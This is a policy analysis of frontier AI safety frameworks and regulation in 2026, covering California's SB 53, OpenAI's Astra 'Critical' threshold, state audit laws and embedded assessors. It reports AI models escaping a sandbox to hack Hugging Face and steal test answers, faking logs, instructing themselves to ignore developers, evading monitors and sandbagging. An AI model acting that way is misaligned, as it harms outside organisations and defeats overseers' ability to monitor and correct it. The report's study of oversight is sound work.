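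OpenAI responded that it had published technical reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. By early December, the attorney general had announced no settlement with OpenAI, no penalty under SB 53 and no conclusion about the Midas Project's accusations.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission could also act on a broken promise, including one that SB 53 no longer covers, because it enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The Commission has long used this ban against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it could apply the same reasoning to the Preparedness Framework.

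A deception case about a safety framework would be harder to prove than one about privacy, because many customers care what a company does with their data but few choose a coding tool for its developer's safeguards against misalignment. The Commission would have a better case over a prominent claim, such as an assurance that a company tests its models securely.

The Commission also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order could constrain a developer more than SB 53 does, because the developer could not change the order simply by publishing a reason.

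### Other developers

xAI may also have committed a breach, as Zhu found no published justification for its June 2026 revision. A case over that revision may be easier to prove than one against OpenAI, because a court would need to establish only that the changes were material and that xAI had not explained them in time.

It is less clear whether Anthropic broke SB 53 through the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which it disclosed itself. That depends on how much of the gap fell after January 2026 and what Anthropic's compliance document promised at the time. In September, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

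In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalty, so they too used the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the claim that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and "must be stopped", which is broader than an accusation that they failed to follow their frameworks.

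OpenAI has probably attracted more accusations about its framework partly because it made promises that outsiders could check. The Midas Project could look for a named safeguard at a named threshold, and for a tier in each system card. It could not check xAI in the same way on information that xAI said it "may publish", because publishing it was optional. The number of accusations is therefore a poor guide to which company takes the least care.

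## OpenAI's Astra model and the "Critical" threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI faced the "Critical" threshold, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, for the first time. It had promised to stop developing any model that reached this level until it had worked out adequate safeguards, and its Astra model was close to release. This was the hardest test so far of a threshold that a developer had set for itself. OpenAI slowed its work and paid for new safeguards, then released Astra within a month. It is hard to say how much the threshold contributed to the slowdown, because other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems a few weeks earlier, which could also have led OpenAI to slow down.

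### What OpenAI had promised

The "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks is much like tier 3 in OpenAI's compliance document. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In the framework, OpenAI warned that such a model could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

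If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development", but only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, which could happen well before the safeguards are working.

For "Critical" models, OpenAI also set a separate duty to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. The duty applies throughout development, but OpenAI doesn't have to stop if it judges the safeguards sufficient. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the April 2025 text, uses this softer wording to summarise the rule.

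OpenAI also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a decision, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI routinely tests models before deployment, and tests a model earlier only if its forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous during development. A model could therefore cross the threshold in training some time before anyone checked.

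### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. Two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

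Outside experts soon asked whether these models had already reached "Critical". *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the unreleased model "looks awfully like" it had. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed, on a plain reading of the threshold, but thought it was debatable whether the flaws the models exploited covered "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers.

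The phrase about severity levels applies to only one of the two ways to reach the threshold, so it matters less than it seems. The other way requires a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, and the models had improvised an attack that nobody asked for. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack was not new enough or that the target was not well enough defended. It evidently decided not to designate the models "Critical", because it later described Astra, which was not involved in the incident, as the first model to receive that designation.

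The incident also weakened OpenAI's defence in the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had argued that its safeguards against misalignment applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, but the models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI might still argue that the clause covers only "large-scale internal deployment" and that a test is not a deployment.

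### From the first warning to the release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from early tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI tightened security around the model and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, while other work on the model continued.

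OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of work on Astra. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

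OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. There was also some doubt about who was applying the existing one. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed.

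OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra "Critical". In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The public learned that Astra had crossed the threshold from the same post in which OpenAI announced that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release.

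OpenAI published some evidence for its confidence. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

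OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Selected organisations got it first, and paying users were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI initially limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. It conceded that its safety checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

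Monitoring was a weaker safeguard for Astra than for its predecessor. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI replied that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules, and that it had evaded monitoring mostly when testers asked it to. This is a fair reply, but it means relying more on the model to behave well and less on monitoring to catch bad behaviour. The framework did not require anyone outside OpenAI to agree that this was enough.

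### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra, although the clause on halting makes no exception for work done under tighter security. OpenAI could argue that Astra did not formally reach the threshold until 1 September, when the company already considered its safeguards sufficient. It could also argue that it had already "specified" what the clause requires, because it set out stricter controls on 7 August, the day it announced the possible problem.

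OpenAI's practice is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule out that it has. By that standard, Astra counted as "Critical" from early August, which is hard to reconcile with the argument about the date.

The argument about specified controls is better, though not conclusive, since OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had spent the previous weeks defining its security requirements. If the argument is right, the halt could have ended almost as soon as it began. OpenAI probably did not clearly break its promise, mainly because the promise was easy to keep.

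OpenAI could also have tried to use its exception for rivals' conduct, but that requires a public acknowledgement, which OpenAI did not make in any of its four announcements between 7 August and 3 September.

### The September pause and the shelved model

On 16 September, after Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, an unreleased model from the Astra family had written itself instructions to ignore messages from developers (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

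On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped that run, and later paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to the company's explanation quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This pause was broader than the one in August, but the quoted explanation does not mention the "Critical" threshold.

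OpenAI was under pressure when it announced the wider pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. President Trump, however, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

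The pause ended on 1 October. Reuters had reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said that the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

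Shelving a finished model is a stronger sign of restraint than delaying one for a few weeks, but the cyber threshold does not explain the decision. OpenAI had already released one "Critical" model and soon released another version of Astra. The framework lists a model's alignment among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a release is safe, but sets no minimum score. OpenAI seems to have applied a standard that was not in the published text.

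### What happened to the rewrite

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten framework. The latest known version, from April 2025, still contains the promise to halt development. OpenAI had expected to revise it before any model reached "Critical", but Astra reached the threshold first.

OpenAI has published several new rules outside the framework. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training environments and how OpenAI had used its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

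*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the most complete account. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with tools, after the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

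These practices could eventually constrain OpenAI more than the old clause did. A rule against training without an approved safety case would apply to every frontier model, whether or not it had reached "Critical", and OpenAI would have to make the case before training began. But OpenAI can change a practice described in a blog post even more easily than it can change a framework. If the new framework required safety cases but omitted the halt, it would be stricter than the old one in one way and weaker in another, and its effect would depend largely on who had to approve the safety cases.

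When OpenAI designated Astra "Critical", it described the consequence as "stronger safeguards during development and before release" and did not mention a duty to halt. This hints at how OpenAI may treat the clause.

### Did the threshold cause the slowdown?

OpenAI linked its various measures to different causes, and separating them helps to answer the question.

| Measure | Reason OpenAI gave |
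|---|---|
| Immediate stop in July to frontier models running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause of some reinforcement learning | Mainly the incident, with the finding about Astra adding urgency |
| Pause from 7 August of Astra work that did not meet new controls | The "Critical" threshold |
| Monitoring of training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Both, as part of a general tightening |
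| Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | The "Critical" threshold |
| Delay of the largest training run until 28 August | The need for better security and more evidence of alignment |
| Limits on access to Astra's strongest cyber functions | The model's cyber capabilities |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | A gap in network restrictions |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

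The main evidence for the threshold is what OpenAI did on 7 August. Astra had not attacked anyone, and outsiders could not have known its test results. OpenAI still announced the finding within a day, paused some of the work and restricted the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as "required by the company's preparedness framework". This is close to the best kind of evidence that a framework constrained a company.

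The threshold also gave staff a definition, agreed long before the decision, that they could cite when arguing for delay. Without one, they would have had to persuade managers, while the company was preparing to sell Astra, that the model was dangerous enough to justify delaying it. OpenAI says the framework had already led it to strengthen safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the "High" threshold for biology.

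But the Hugging Face incident explains more of the measures in the table. OpenAI restricted its research clusters before it had any finding about Astra, and it extended the new monitoring to models it rated only "High". Some of the work may also have been overdue, since Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI would therefore have had reason to improve its security even if Astra had been a weaker model.

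Other companies' behaviour also suggests that the threshold was not the main cause. Anthropic, whose policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in much the same way in April, before the Hugging Face incident. A large company may limit access to a model that can break into well-protected systems simply to protect its customers and itself.

OpenAI told reporters that the August measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That may be true, but OpenAI's account does not settle the question, because any company would rather say it was following its own rules than responding to an embarrassing failure.

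One criticism of OpenAI is that its old framework was loose enough for it to continue much of its work on Astra without changing the text. This is better supported than another criticism sceptics might make, that OpenAI changed the rules once they became inconvenient. The timing does look suspicious, because OpenAI announced the rewrite only 11 days after it first had to take the "Critical" threshold seriously. But it had said in 2025 that it would revise the framework at about this point, and there is no new text to show that it has removed anything.

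In August, the threshold probably led OpenAI to tighten its controls on Astra earlier and disclose more than it otherwise would have. It was probably not the main reason for the training pauses, which followed containment failures, and it did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model.

### What part the law played

None of OpenAI's four announcements between 7 August and 3 September mentions a legal duty. The promise to halt was in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, not its compliance document, so California's attorney general would have struggled to enforce it under SB 53. OpenAI's failure to publish a tier for Astra would have been a separate obstacle.

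SB 53 bans misleading statements, so OpenAI would have taken a legal risk by ignoring its published promise. That may have given it a reason to be seen to act on the threshold. But there is no public sign that the law affected the decision, and OpenAI could also have avoided the risk by deleting the promise.

The law did not lead to the disclosure of the incidents either. The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's duty to report. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing the September incidents "voluntarily" because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI then set its own deadlines, promising to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12.

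The EU Code applied more directly to the decision to release Astra, because OpenAI had to defend its risk assessment to the AI Office. The Office's enforcement powers had begun five days before the first announcement about the model. Having to defend the assessment may have encouraged OpenAI to document its safeguards carefully, but its report is confidential and the Commission has not publicly objected to the release.

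OpenAI has since said it wants governments to set safety and security requirements for frontier developers, and that it will advocate compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Until such rules exist, OpenAI can remove the halt clause whenever it publishes the new framework, and SB 53 would probably not require it to give a reason.

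## New York, Illinois and the proposals to tighten the laws

In SB 53's first year, New York and Illinois passed similar laws, and lawmakers and companies proposed going further. Most of these laws and proposals let developers keep writing their own frameworks but add requirements for faster reporting or outside checks. Proposals to stop developers from choosing their own thresholds gained support only at the end of 2026.

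The table sorts the responses by what they mainly change: procedure (what developers must publish or report), verification (who checks their claims) or substance (the thresholds and safeguards themselves).

| Response | Status in early December 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Procedure: faster incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Verification: yearly audits from 2028 |
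| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Verification: rules for assessors and auditors |
| OpenAI's request to amend SB 53 | Not adopted | Procedure: incidents during training and testing |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | Proposal | Verification: audits and government tests |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Under revision | Verification, with a narrow power to block models |
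| California's AB 1 | Introduced on 7 December | Verification: evaluators inside companies |
| California's SB 27 | Introduced on 7 December | Substance: limits on using AI to build AI |
| OpenAI's call for shared thresholds | Published on 30 November | Substance: common conditions for further progress |

### Faster reports and yearly audits

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), whereas California allows 15 days. Both states cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office gave a maximum of $3 million for later violations, so New York's maximum fine is higher than California's only for repeat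 violations.

New York's bill once looked much tougher. Before Hochul signed it, SF Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that New York's lawmakers had largely preserved stiff fines, while California's had weakened a duty to report hacking.

Illinois made the larger change to the design of these laws. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California had dropped the same requirement from SB 53 a year earlier. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted in early 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

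### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

A shorter deadline helps only if the law covers the incident, and California's officials decided that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
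- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Late amendments had narrowed some of these categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", in the words of an analysis for the California Assembly. The attack injured nobody, so only the fourth category could plausibly apply. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

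The question is less clear-cut than Snow's answer suggests. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. They did this during a test, but SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception, and this one measured hacking. Officials could still argue that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

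Wiener told Pho that SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. The bill's text partly supports him. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or when important controls failed, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The requirement would have applied even if no one was hurt, but OpenAI could have disputed whether stealing the answers to a test increased that risk.

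At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### What OpenAI asked for and what passed

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that on 21 August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once fought. OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

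In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for developers to notify the affected organisation promptly in writing. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier opposition to it.

The request would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would not have covered a model that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring without affecting anyone else's systems, although such sabotage could be an earlier warning of the same danger. Most of the request concerns procedure, but a duty to monitor models in training would set a minimum safeguard, which SB 53 does not currently do.

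No amendment to SB 53 seems to have passed. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the legislative session ended with the governor's signing deadline on 30 September. Newsom's spokesperson told Pho that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the first serious attempt to update SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, summarises it in *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside a company) and "actual enforcement". The bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the EU's current level, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. Attorney General Bonta is a co-sponsor, which suggests he too thinks SB 53 needs strengthening.

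### What an auditor can check

Under a law like Illinois's, an auditor has to judge each company largely against the company's own framework. But an auditor with access to internal records can still check whether a promised test took place before a release, whether a filter was running when the company said it was, and whether the right committee approved the decision. A yearly audit might have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers sooner.

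An auditor could have checked xAI's former numerical limit on restricted questions by rerunning the test. Auditors can do much less with a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. They can confirm that managers considered the evidence and recorded a conclusion, but if the framework leaves the judgement to the managers, a lenient conclusion does not breach it. Financial auditors have less trouble with this, because companies do not write their own accounting rules. Fines already give AI companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, and audits could add to it.

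Even so, audits would help enforcement. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an American advocacy group, warns that without outside verification the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The record so far fits this warning. The Midas Project based its accusations against OpenAI on published documents and could not have detected a missed test that nobody had disclosed.

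The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, published in November 2026, is more sympathetic to SB 53 and calls it a "critical first step". But it concludes that California must strengthen its evaluation and assessment system and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. Both are large parts of the verification needed for a "trust but verify" approach. The report also treats the level of detail required in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. Requiring more detail would make audits more useful while still letting companies set their own thresholds.

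California has started to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out assessments needed for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The provisions that Xinhua describes govern who may audit a company and do not oblige a frontier developer to hire an auditor, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests a broader duty. Illinois's audits begin a year before the deadline for California's register.

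### OpenAI's trial of outside assessors

OpenAI has begun a voluntary trial of closer outside checking. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. The argument for such access is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

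On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
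- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is reporting mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms leave OpenAI with considerable control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves the lab's staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, may publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house, which is a serious restriction because one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

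Apollo has similar limits. According to its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it considers this right to explain the limits of its work essential.

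Few observers think this amounts to employee-like access. Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had proposed standards in September, recommending continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI had also published its own principles for assessors, and one of them gives companies time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors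 should test* (2026).

The trial could test OpenAI's safety claims more deeply than an audit of paperwork would. But none of the announced assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own framework. An earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, by METR and Redwood Research, had a similar gap. Pho reports that the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. They also looked at only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. An auditor appointed under a law would be more useful if the law set the scope of the audit instead of leaving it to the company.

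### Federal plans and the objections

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed federal rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) called for yearly independent audits, using common standards, of whether large developers carry out their frameworks. Under this proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, would eventually evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the Center missed its deadline.

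Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model, but only if it showed a court that the risk was catastrophic and imminent. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). A power to block a model would still go further than SB 53 or OpenAI's plan, although the government might rarely be able to meet that test before the harm occurred.

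Both plans would also override some state laws, so that a developer doesn't have to follow several versions of the same rule. That argument is reasonable in general but not very strong for these laws, because a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Pre-emption would do more harm if Congress adopted a weaker rule and prevented states from improving on it. Illinois might then lose its audits before the first one happened. Anthropic said the wording of its pre-emption clause was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

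The objection that it is too early to set standards is stronger. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditing laws because national and international standards were still developing, and it feared more fragmentation. The Carnegie report partly agrees, warning that acting too early could lock in ineffective policies. A fixed list of tests could be obsolete by the time Illinois's first audits begin. But an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even if the science of AI risk is unsettled.

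The largest developers can easily afford audit fees, so cost is a weaker objection to auditing them. A shortage of qualified assessors could be a bigger problem, especially if a release has to wait for them. OpenAI's blueprint lets the release go ahead anyway, which protects companies from delay but gives the government's evaluation less force when its staff are busiest.

### Thresholds that apply to everyone

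Audits and faster reports leave the substance of frameworks to the companies. On 30 November OpenAI went further with *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, which proposes shared safety standards based on two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the second is that progress past each capability threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards (quoted in Downes, 2026).

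If governments made such thresholds binding, developers could no longer set their own or raise them when a model came close to reaching them. The exceptions based on rivals' conduct would also lose much of their justification, because the rivals would face the same rule. OpenAI had called in September for common standards on when development should slow or stop, so this built on its earlier position.

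OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. This number would be harder to reinterpret than OpenAI's present "holistic judgment", but it measures general ability, and a model could become much better at hacking without a large change in its score. The proposal also leaves open who decides whether safeguards are "sufficient". If each developer decided, developers would still make the most important judgement themselves, as they do now. Downes dismisses the whole plan as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits", which is too harsh, because the proposal would require proof before further progress. However, OpenAI has not yet set values for the limits.

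SB 27, which Josh Becker introduced in California a week later, is more concrete. According to Mowshowitz, it would cap the share of computing power that developers devote to AI research and development, require minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. The government could adjust the limits over time. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, but he expects good objections to its main provisions and admits that he would not have supported anything like it a year earlier.

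## What older laws requiring self-written safety plans achieved

SB 53 has bound developers for less than a year, too short a time to measure its results. Governments have required factories, food processors and chemical plants to write their own safety plans since at least the 1980s, and researchers have found that some of these laws reduced harm. But the best-documented successes were in reducing pollution or illnesses, which people can count in a way that they can't count catastrophic AI risk.

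### Management-based regulation

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses that name for laws that require a firm to study the risks of its own operations and plan its own response. Some of these laws also require the firm to carry out the plan. The paper contrasts management-based regulation with the more familiar laws that prescribe equipment or procedures, such as a particular filter on a chimney, or set a result, such as a maximum level of emissions.

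They argue that this approach is most useful when the other two fail. A regulator can't enforce a result that it can't measure at reasonable cost, and it can't sensibly prescribe one method for firms that differ widely or whose technology keeps changing. Catastrophic AI risk is hard to measure. The large frontier developers are few and build fairly similar models, so the main reason for flexibility is how fast the technology changes. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends the approach for AI in general, from self-driving cars to chatbots, but warns that good results are "never guaranteed".

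The main difficulty is that a firm may not want to find out what it ought to do. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a firm that sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million. Planning is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan.

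A law that makes firms follow their plans therefore also needs a way to make them plan properly, because otherwise they have a reason to leave out anything expensive. SB 53 clearly requires developers to follow their frameworks but only weakly checks what the frameworks contain, so by this reasoning it gives them that incentive. OpenAI's compliance document omits some of the company's more specific voluntary promises, which is consistent with this.

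### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

The best evidence comes from laws on toxic chemicals that 14 American states adopted. Public alarm about a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn led to the Massachusetts law of 1989. Campaigners seemed likely to win bans on many chemicals, and industry negotiated a planning law instead, according to Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*. Firms had to analyse how they used toxic chemicals, write a plan to use less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it. They did not have to follow the plan, and the public could not see it.

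*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to test the effect of the 14 states' laws. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which large plants must publicly report their releases of certain chemicals every year. Plants covered by the laws and plants outside them were therefore already disclosing their pollution, so the study measured the effect of planning on top of disclosure.

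Simply comparing states would have been misleading. In *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a review of a book on these strategies, Speir notes that releases at first seemed to fall much faster in states with planning laws, but that those states had lower releases before the laws began. Bennear compared changes at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not, and accounted for differences between the plants, other regulations and the environmental attitudes of each state's residents.

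The final report on the wider research project, Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, found that plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by 30 per cent more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. Ramirez Harrington's *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* similarly found that, between 1991 and 2001, facilities owned by S&P 500 companies adopted more prevention measures in states that required planning and reporting.

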